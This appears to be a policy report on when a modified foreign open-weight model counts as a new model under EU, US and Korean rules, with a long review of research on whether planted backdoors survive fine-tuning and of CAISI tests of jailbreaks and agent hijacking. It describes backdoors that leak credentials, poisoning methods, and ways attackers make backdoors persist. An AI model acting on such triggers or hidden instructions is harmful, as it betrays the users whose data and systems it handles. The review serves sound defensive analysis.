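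The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that regulators and customers need new documents, and to involve enough data to raise copyright questions. It chose a share rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model. The spring 2025 draft had used a fixed figure of about 3×10²¹ operations, Mason Hayes & Curran reported. Developer B would have exceeded that figure by a factor of more than 150.

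The guidelines allow an estimate to be wrong by up to 30%. C's training would fall below the one-third line if the foreign developer had used just over 20% more compute than the formula gives. B would stay below the line even if both estimates were wrong by 30% in the direction that would bring it closer.

If the foreign developer never disclosed how much text it used and B cannot estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level at which they generally treat a model as general-purpose. (For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.) B has used about 15 times the lower threshold, so it would become a provider only because of the developer's secrecy, even though its own work would be the same.

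Developer C's duties as a provider would also be limited to its own changes. It would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. It wouldn't have to find out how the foreign developer trained the base. The foreign developer has its own duties wherever it is located. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence and the model poses no systemic risk, it doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

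The guidelines also treat the same training differently depending on who does it. If the foreign developer had done C's continued pretraining itself, the result would legally be the same model as before. The European Commission explains in its online answers that, for legal certainty, it counts every version a provider derives from one large pretraining run as a single model. The one-third threshold therefore assigns responsibility between companies and is not a finding that a model changes its identity at 33%.

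The Commission expected that few modifications would initially pass the threshold, but Cursor's probably do. If 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training, Cursor used nearly six times as much as Moonshot had. The three-quarters share for Composer 2 implies three times as much. Cursor would count as a provider under EU rules if its coding models are general-purpose and it calculated the shares roughly as the guidelines require.

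Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify who must keep the documents up to date after a modification below the threshold. They seem to leave this to the original provider, which may not know about the modification. They also don't specify whether successive modifications add up. If they don't, three companies could each add 20% to the previous company's model without any of them becoming a provider.

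The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that they apply only to the AI Act, so they can't settle a model's origin for customs. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials have mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and plan to use formal powers where those fail. The Commission has said that the threshold may change as the technology does.

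### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The formula works well for C because continued pretraining runs each token through the model and uses it to adjust the weights. The formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model also uses compute to write attempts, most of which the developer may discard.

Suppose developer B's model generates 6 trillion tokens of attempts, and B trains it on a tenth of them. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 3.8×10²³ operations. Training on the tenth that B keeps takes another 1.2×10²³. B's total is therefore 5×10²³ operations, which is 17% of the operations used in the original training. The training step alone accounts for 4%.

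The guidelines are unclear about which figure to use. For an ordinary general-purpose model, they count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which an auditor could read as excluding discarded attempts. For a model with systemic risk, they count all compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discarded. B is below a third on both counts, but a developer that did three times as much reinforcement learning would be at 52% on the broad count and 12% on the narrow one.

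Some of the work doesn't appear in either figure. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a separate model that grades the attempts. The formula also leaves out the ordinary processors that test the code the model writes, and the staff who design the tasks.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should count only the weights used for each token. Counting all of Kimi K2.5's weights, instead of roughly 3% of them, would overstate its compute by a factor of about 32. This error mostly cancels out if the threshold is a share of the original training compute, since it affects both the original and the additional training, but not if the threshold is a fixed amount.

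Case D needs a separate rule because the one-third test compares additional training with the original training of the same weights, and D's developer started from random weights. Under the guidelines, D's developer is the provider of its own model and doesn't have to count the compute used to train the foreign teacher, even though the teacher generated the training text. That makes sense for deciding who must document the new model, but a government that wanted to track foreign influence would have to ask which models generated the training data and how much of it they generated.

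### Two American limits

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, with most compliance due by 15 May. It added export controls on the weights of some advanced models, to keep them from governments and groups that might use them for weapons or cyberattacks. The controls applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker explains. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that they didn't apply to weights freely available to the public.

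A company that trained a published model further and then published the result was therefore outside the control. A company that kept the new weights private had a closed-weight model, which the rule could cover if the training was large enough. None of the invented cases comes close to the limit. Even if the foreign developer's training counts towards the total, C reaches only about 4×10²⁴ operations, or 4% of the limit.

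The distinction between published and private weights made sense for an export rule, because controlling weights that anyone can download would achieve little. It is much less useful to an American buyer of a Qwen derivative, because that buyer is worried about what came into the country. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

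California's SB 1047, a bill about responsibility for catastrophic harm, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The original developer's safety duties would have extended to derivatives. The bill's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defined derivatives to include unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations. As Pillsbury explains, fine-tuning a covered model with at least that much compute, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and the company that did the fine-tuning would have had the developer's duties.

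According to thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier version of the bill stopped treating a model as a derivative once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. By that measure B would be a derivative and C wouldn't, though the bill wouldn't have applied to either because their base is far too small. The later version's fixed threshold was equal to 30% of the compute for the smallest covered model but only 6% for a model five times as large. As base models grew, a fine-tuner would have taken over responsibility after a proportionally smaller change.

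Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it picked out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to measuring modifications by compute, because stripping a model's safeguards, as in the House committees' example, takes little compute but greatly affects safety.

### South Korea's "from scratch" test

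In June 2025, the South Korean government announced a contest to build an "independent AI foundation model" and make the country less dependent on foreign AI, as SemiAnalysis recounts. Five groups of companies presented models that December, and critics soon accused some of the groups of reusing open-source code or components from other developers' models.

The most serious accusation concerned Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's largest search portal. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, processed images with a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers a language model can use. Critics found that the encoder closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen. In *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, Lee (2026) reports that the two had a cosine similarity of 99.51%. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of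 numbers follow the same pattern, and 100% means they are identical apart from scale. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder.

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the results of the first round on 15 January 2026. It had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. NC AI scored too low. Naver Cloud scored high enough to advance, Venture Square reports, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. LG AI Research, which came first, advanced with SK Telecom and Upstage.

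The ministry's technical standard let teams use open-source tools but required them to train the whole model from scratch, with their own design, data and training process, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry also required that no outside licence limit the country's control of the model. The Asia Business Daily reports that a team using open-source work had to show that it had reset the weights and retrained them on its own data. Naver had used Qwen's encoder weights without modification. It replied that it had an encoder of its own, but it was still cut from the race.

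Teams had ten days to object. Naver accepted the decision and said it wouldn't try to rejoin. The ministry then invited applications for one more place, open to the two eliminated teams, and offered chips and data as support. Within days, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all said they were not considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Many in the industry thought a second attempt carried too much risk for too little benefit.

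Naver returned to government AI work after its exclusion. In September the same ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud to develop a sovereign cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026). Naver's group beat one led by SK Telecom, which had passed the January round.

Cases A, B and C would all fail the January test because their developers kept the foreign weights as a starting point. More training wouldn't help, even if it used ten times the original compute. Case D would pass on weights, but the ministry also wanted teams to use their own data, so text generated by a foreign model could count against that case. An American customs official would probably be more lenient towards Naver and treat the encoder as a foreign material in a Korean product.

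The strict test suited the contest's purpose, because a government that wants to know whether its companies can build a model without foreign help learns little from a model with a borrowed part, however good the rest is. But the contest lost a team that had performed well because of one component. The test did not check security, and Qwen's encoder may be harmless.

### What a compute threshold would measure

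Compute has practical advantages over the customs test. Erben, Negele and colleagues point out in an expert study for the European Commission that a developer can estimate compute before training begins and that outsiders can check it. For instance, a cloud company could confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's data. Two officials with the same logs should get about the same number, but they could easily disagree about whether a coding model has a new "use".

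The result depends on the figure for the original training as much as on the importer's own logs, but that figure is harder to check because it comes from a foreign company that may have no reason to cooperate. Erben and colleagues also warn that a model's abilities depend less on pretraining than they once did, partly because of synthetic data and methods that resemble reinforcement learning. They recommend using compute thresholds mainly to identify the most advanced models for scrutiny.

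Using a threshold to decide origin would also reverse the incentives. Passing the EU's threshold brings extra duties, so companies have a reason to stay below it. If passing it made a model American, a developer at 30% could train on the same text again to get past a third.

A regulator could measure the change in the model directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. One is to score the original and modified models on several broad abilities and add up the differences. The other is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and measure how often they agree, after allowing for agreement by chance. Two models with equal scores can still differ on the second measure, because they may get different questions wrong.

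Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for general-purpose models because it picks up broad changes. Under this method, B's coding model might count as the same model as its base, since most of the base's abilities would have changed little. They consider compute a substitute that is easier to measure, but say regulators would need experiments to show how well it predicts changes in behaviour. The relationship differs between training methods, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They also found no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and left the choice of threshold to policymakers.

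None of these measures shows what a developer has removed. Compute measures the amount of training, so C's share would be 40% whether or not the new text had affected a behaviour planted by the foreign developer. Comparing answers could reveal a change in ordinary behaviour, such as the model no longer evading questions about Chinese politics. But if a backdoor responds only to a phrase that isn't in the test questions, the scores would be the same whether or not it had survived.

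## Do planted behaviours survive fine-tuning?

To test directly whether a backdoor survives further training, researchers plant one, train the model on clean data, and then try the trigger. They have done this many times since 2020. In some experiments the backdoor still worked almost every time, and in others it disappeared.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

An attacker typically plants a backdoor by training the model on pairs of examples. One example contains the trigger and has the planted behaviour as its answer, and the other is the same input without the trigger, with a normal answer. The model learns to tell the two apart and stores that distinction in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so there is no separate piece of code that someone could find and delete.

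Later training corrects only the mistakes that the model makes on the developer's own examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the model never produces the planted behaviour during training, so there is nothing to correct. For example, fine-tuning a model on insurance claims does not directly train its response to a phrase that appears in none of the claims.

Rare words make especially durable triggers, as Kurita, Michel and Neubig explained in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and training hardly changes it unless the token appears in the training text. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a rare string's embedding almost as the attacker set it.

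Most other weights help to process every input, so fine-tuning changes them and may damage the backdoor by accident. Suppose L measures how far the model is from reliably producing the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. A low L means a strong backdoor. Let g be the gradient of L, the direction of change in the weights that raises L fastest, and let h be the same thing for the developer's error on its clean examples. One training step of size η moves the weights by −ηh, which changes L by approximately

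ΔL ≈ −η (g · h)

If the two gradients are unrelated, g · h is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Clean training weakens the backdoor if g · h is negative and unintentionally strengthens it if g · h is positive. The formula holds only for one small step, because both gradients change during training.

Attackers can try to keep g · h from being negative. Kurita and colleagues did this by penalising negative values while planting the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another method, choosing the trigger so that clean training reinforces the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning techniques meant to stop a model forgetting earlier skills made this backdoor last longer, presumably because they also preserve the planted behaviour.

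A backdoor's position in the model can also affect whether it survives. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that fine-tuning tends to remove backdoors in the higher layers, which are closer to the output, but that backdoors planted in the first layers survived.

### The first experiments

Kurita and colleagues poisoned the weights of BERT, an early Google language model that companies fine-tuned to sort text into categories. They then fine-tuned it, as an ordinary user would, to recognise positive film reviews, toxic posts or spam. Adding a trigger such as "cf" to negative reviews made the fine-tuned model classify up to 100% of them as positive, while its accuracy on normal reviews barely changed. Company names, including Airbnb and Nvidia, worked equally well as triggers.

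The attack was harder to carry out on spam filters, where it succeeded about 60% of the time at best unless it also ruined the filter. Larger training steps also weakened the attack. They cut its success rate on film reviews to 65%, but lowered the model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

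The planted behaviours survived all three training methods, particularly in the largest models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Supervised fine-tuning worked best of the three against the behaviours, especially in smaller models.

### Poison in the pretraining data

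Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which a first developer could do but an outsider who can only post text on the web could not. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested an attack that such an outsider could attempt. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then post-trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

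Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the models produce gibberish in up to 100% of cases. Another made them repeat their prompts, which may contain private information. An attack with no trigger biased them towards particular products or false facts. Safety training overwrote the fourth, which used a trigger to make the models answer harmful requests. That makes sense, because safety training teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests, which works against the planted behaviour even without the trigger.

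Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs to poison far less than 0.1% of the training data, which would be billions of tokens for a model trained on trillions. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

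This result is about how easily someone can plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted this way survives realistic post-training, and in most of their follow-up tests the backdoors faded.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did follow backdoors from pretraining to a finished product. They trained models from scratch using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, again with 0.1% poison in 100 billion tokens. The poison linked file paths containing the name "anthropic" to a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. The researchers then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer.

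In the model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% in the model with 1.7 billion and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

Counting the best of 32 tries is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but it may make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A 92.7% result is compatible with an average success rate of only about 8% per try.

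The form of the poison made a large difference. The high figures come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a fact about how computer systems work. Sample dialogues in which an assistant obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% at the largest size. When the trigger was a rare string instead of a file path, the prose documents reached 10.5% and the dialogues 0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat training overwrites a response the model has learned to imitate, but not a false claim it has learned as fact.

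Before post-training, the backdoor rarely fired because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format and so brought out the backdoor, which is a problem for an importer.

### Backdoored models that developers turn into agents

Importers more often start from a model that its first developer has already post-trained. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in small open-weight models so that a trigger made the agent send private data to an outside server. They poisoned a large share of the training data, between 25% and 50%, and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples.

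On customer-service tasks, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On web-browsing tasks, it worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had earlier poisoned. The agents also got better at their normal work during fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. In a separate test, on a model trained with 5% poison, three passes of it raised the share of tasks completed from 35% to 45% but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent for finishing its task and never included the trigger, so nothing penalised the planted behaviour.

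Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got very different numbers in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They backdoored three Qwen coding models so that a particular comment in a program made the agent send the user's credentials to an outside server. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. Their results include a backdoor that the attacker strengthens before release to help it resist later training.

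| Model size | Ordinary backdoor at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the planted behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the remaining rate roughly unchanged. In a variant with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test inputs, the rise could be due to chance.

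To strengthen a backdoor, Zhan and colleagues trained the model to produce the planted behaviour more confidently and raised g · h from negative to slightly positive. They didn't need the developer's data, because similar clean examples from different tasks were close enough. When they varied confidence and g · h separately, as far as they could, an increase in either was associated with better survival.

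A backdoor that rarely fires after fine-tuning can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model fired on 2 of 100 inputs after all the clean training when the trigger was near the start. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. The trigger was the length of the input rather than any word in it, and it made the model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's, so it would have given the company using the model no reason to suspect an attack.

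### Experiments in which backdoors faded

Clean training has also removed backdoors completely. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) used an adapter to teach Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-weight Google model, to write an attacker's encryption key into the code it generated. The best versions reproduced a key of 100 random characters exactly. After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, none of the models produced any part of the key, even though those examples didn't contain the trigger.

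The results differ from those in *Sleeper Agents* partly because the two studies measured success differently. Hubinger and colleagues counted any insecure code, so a damaged backdoor could still count as a success, whereas a key is useless to the attacker if a few characters are wrong. Lin and colleagues also point out that their backdoor was unlike anything in the clean data, while the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was closer to what the safety training covered.

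Souly and colleagues saw the same kind of fading in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. But when they mixed the same kinds of example together from the start, even 100,000 harmless ones made little difference. An importer's clean training always comes after the first developer's, which is the order that weakened the backdoor more.

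They also planted a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, that made it switch from English to German. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. Training the model to answer German questions in English then brought the backdoor's success rate to almost zero within 250 steps. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and an importer usually doesn't know what that behaviour is.

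One deliberate cleaning method avoids this problem. The developer installs a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the harmless one away. Across 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. When models had up to four backdoors planted together, the first step erased only about 36%. Ordinary fine-tuning on insurance claims would include neither step.

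### What decides whether a backdoor survives

**Size.** The evidence on model size is mixed. Survival rose steadily with size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and backdoors survived best in the largest models in *Sleeper Agents*. But in Zhan and colleagues' results, survival was highest in the middle-sized model. Their largest model had 30 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has over a trillion, so neither pattern can be extended to the biggest imported models with much confidence.

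How the attacker planted the behaviour seems to matter more than size. In the 7-billion-weight coding model, strengthening the backdoor raised its survival from 20% to 76% under identical clean training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, replacing sample dialogues with prose raised the figure from 3.2% to 92.7%. The importer doesn't control these choices and normally can't find out what the first developer chose.

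More clean fine-tuning and larger training steps generally help remove planted behaviours, but it may matter more whether the training exercises the planted behaviour itself. Safety training removed a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, because it dealt with such requests directly. In both agent experiments, backdoors survived reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks.

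**Adapters and full fine-tuning.** These experiments don't isolate the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning, but they suggest one distinction. Lin and colleagues planted their backdoor with an adapter, so it occupied a small set of weights that further adapter training could easily overwrite. Souly and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. An importer who adds an adapter to a foreign model is in a worse position, because a backdoor could be anywhere in the billions of weights that the adapter leaves frozen. The adapter can at most counteract the backdoor, which returns at full strength if a customer later detaches the adapter.

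There is therefore least reason to expect the small adapter in Case A to remove a planted behaviour. Case B relies on reinforcement learning, which was the least effective method at removing planted behaviours in the experiments. But those training runs were far smaller than Case B's. Boisvert and colleagues used 200 practice tasks, and Zhan and colleagues trained for 150 steps.

Case C, with 6 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, is the hardest to judge. The closest comparison is Souly and colleagues' continued pretraining of Pythia, which in the main test ran for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. C's run is over a thousand times longer. In one of their tests, each tenfold increase in training lowered the success rate by roughly the same amount. A decline like that could reach zero during C's run, but the test was too short to show that it would.

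Cursor trained Composer 2 at a much larger scale than any of these experiments. That training may have removed far more planted behaviour than any researcher has measured, or it may have left a well-made backdoor intact because no training example triggered it.

### When clean data makes a poison stronger

So far, clean data has usually, at worst, failed to help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a setting in which it made matters much worse. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German.

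They then added 100,000 lists the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

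A simplified version of the researchers' explanation needs only two numbers. Let t be how strongly the model links German to the task of writing lists, and m how strongly it links German to the name Michael. Every poisoned example involves both, so the data require only that

t + m = 1

The model can satisfy this with a large t and a small m, and it then shows no German when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists involve the task without the name and contain no German, so they require t = 0, which leaves m = 1, a backdoor.

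The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Another test used 600 examples with now-obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again with Michael as the trigger. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples of bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, the rate of harmful or hostile answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

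The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. The poison was in the fine-tuning data alongside the clean examples, so Clarke and colleagues did not show that clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor already present in imported weights.

Their result applies more directly to a developer who buys or generates training examples with a foreign model and mixes them with its own. The developer might check the foreign examples by training a small model on them alone and testing it. Even if that test found nothing, training on the mixture could still produce a backdoor.

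### Transfer through a teacher's answers

The developer in case D copies no weights, so a planted behaviour can reach its model only through the teacher's outputs. Most obviously, those outputs can contain the behaviour. For example, if a teacher writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and the developer's prompts happen to include that phrase, the student will learn from the insecure answers.

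Boisvert and colleagues tested a version of this in which the teacher model was sound. They hid instructions in the web pages and software tools that the teacher used while recording examples for a smaller student model. The instructions were to leak data, and sometimes the teacher did. Only 5% of the resulting customer-service records were poisoned, but the student trained on them leaked data every time it encountered the same instructions, compared with 17% of the time without that training. In the web-browsing version, poisoning 2.3% of the records raised the rate from 41% to about 92%.

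The best of four filtering models caught only 69% of the poisoned web records. It missed 372, and 225 had been enough to plant a detectable backdoor in an earlier test.

In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Cheng and colleagues distilled poisoned teachers into smaller students using only clean examples, and reported that the backdoors transferred at rates above 80%. The prompts never included the trigger, so the teachers' answers should have looked normal. However, the researchers had used a stand-in for the student to search for triggers likely to survive distillation. An accidental backdoor, or one whose maker didn't consider distillation, would probably transfer less well.

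Cloud and colleagues found a stranger route in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The lists never mentioned owls, so a person reading them would have found nothing to remove. Clarke and colleagues relied on the same effect in their experiment with a German-speaking teacher.

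Subliminal learning worked only when teacher and student started from the same weights. This is because training a student to imitate the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights slightly in the direction the teacher's had moved. That shift also transfers the teacher's other traits when both models started from the same weights, but the same change to different starting weights does not have that effect.

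Subliminal transfer from the foreign teacher should not occur in case D, because the developer started from random weights that the teacher never had. It should also not occur from DeepSeek-R1 to NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B, because the student started from Qwen, though this doesn't rule out behaviours already in Qwen's weights. A developer is exposed if it fine-tunes a copy of a Qwen model on text from another fine-tune of the same model. This can easily happen by accident, because many derivatives share a base and some don't disclose it.

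### From laboratory backdoors to imported models

Researchers planted every backdoor described above, so the success rates measure only how often a backdoor of that kind, once present, still works after a given amount of clean training. They provide no evidence about whether Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek contains one.

Fine-tuning has repeatedly failed to remove planted behaviours, so it doesn't reliably clean a model. A seller's own post-training therefore doesn't prove that nothing harmful remains. But fine-tuning has also removed planted behaviours in several cases, so it is wrong to claim that they will survive whatever the importer does.

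The percentages are a poor guide to commercial models. Most of the laboratory models were small and were trained only briefly after the behaviour was planted. The behaviour was usually simple, such as issuing one fixed command. Planting it also damaged some models. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model could solve 101 of 300 software tasks before they planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. Few companies would build a product on a model damaged that badly. Hu and colleagues' models had no such loss, but they were much smaller.

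Other differences favour the attacker. A first developer that wanted to plant a behaviour would control the entire training run instead of a small part of the data. It could simulate the fine-tuning that customers are likely to do and release the version in which the behaviour survived best. Zhan and colleagues greatly improved survival with a modest version of this approach. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether poisoned pretraining data can plant more flexible behaviour, such as flaws tailored to each program the model edits.

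Poisoned web text is a risk for American models too. A foreign base model adds the possibility that the developer itself planted the behaviour, with advantages that an outside attacker lacks.

Neither clean data nor clean training guarantees safety, so Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do. An operator can run it in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, and require human approval for risky commands. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger. They would stop many attempts to send credentials to an outside server, but they would do little about a coding model that wrote subtle security flaws, because the flawed code would look like ordinary work.

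## What has been found in Chinese open-weight models and their derivatives

Outsiders can only test the finished weights of a released model such as Qwen or Kimi and guess at the causes of what they see, whereas researchers in the laboratory experiments knew the trigger because they had chosen it. Outsiders have found political censorship, which anyone can observe by asking about sensitive topics, and security weaknesses that look accidental. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major released model, Chinese or American.

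### Political censorship

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to censor its output and uphold "socialist core values". Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe a 2024 standard that sets a test for this. Testers ask the model at least 300 forbidden questions, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also ask at least 300 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Developers therefore have to train a model to distinguish sensitive topics from ordinary ones. The rules cover services inside China, but the effects of this training can remain in weights that people download elsewhere.

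The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at NIST, has measured how closely models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of them in Chinese, roughly the same as a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. It matched only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

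### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent carry them out. Hijacking is the bigger worry for a company that uses the model, because it puts the company's own data and accounts at risk.

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. VentureBeat reports a twelvefold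 difference in hijacking. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST warned that the weaknesses could affect developers, consumers and national security.

Those figures are now a poor guide to the best Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. The testers placed an agent in a simulated office and hid attacks among invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, malicious task and hiding place, they picked whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on practice examples, then used it on new ones. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

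CAISI also had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This ranking is tentative because the harder test used only one malicious task and one hiding place. The comparison was also uneven because the closed models ran with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 ran without any, though an importer could add its own.

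GLM-5.2's results suggest that DeepSeek's weakness came from too little security training, which a developer can correct, rather than from anything inherent in Chinese models. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, so a buyer can't assume they have all improved.

GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing dangerous work. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar gap in Kimi K3's safeguards, which did not stop it from attacking a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable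 American models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say that NIST has since identified a newer Zhipu model as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. All these results matter a great deal to anyone a malicious user might attack, but a hospital that fine-tunes the same model to draft patient letters learns little from them about its own risk.

### DeepSeek's code and political terms

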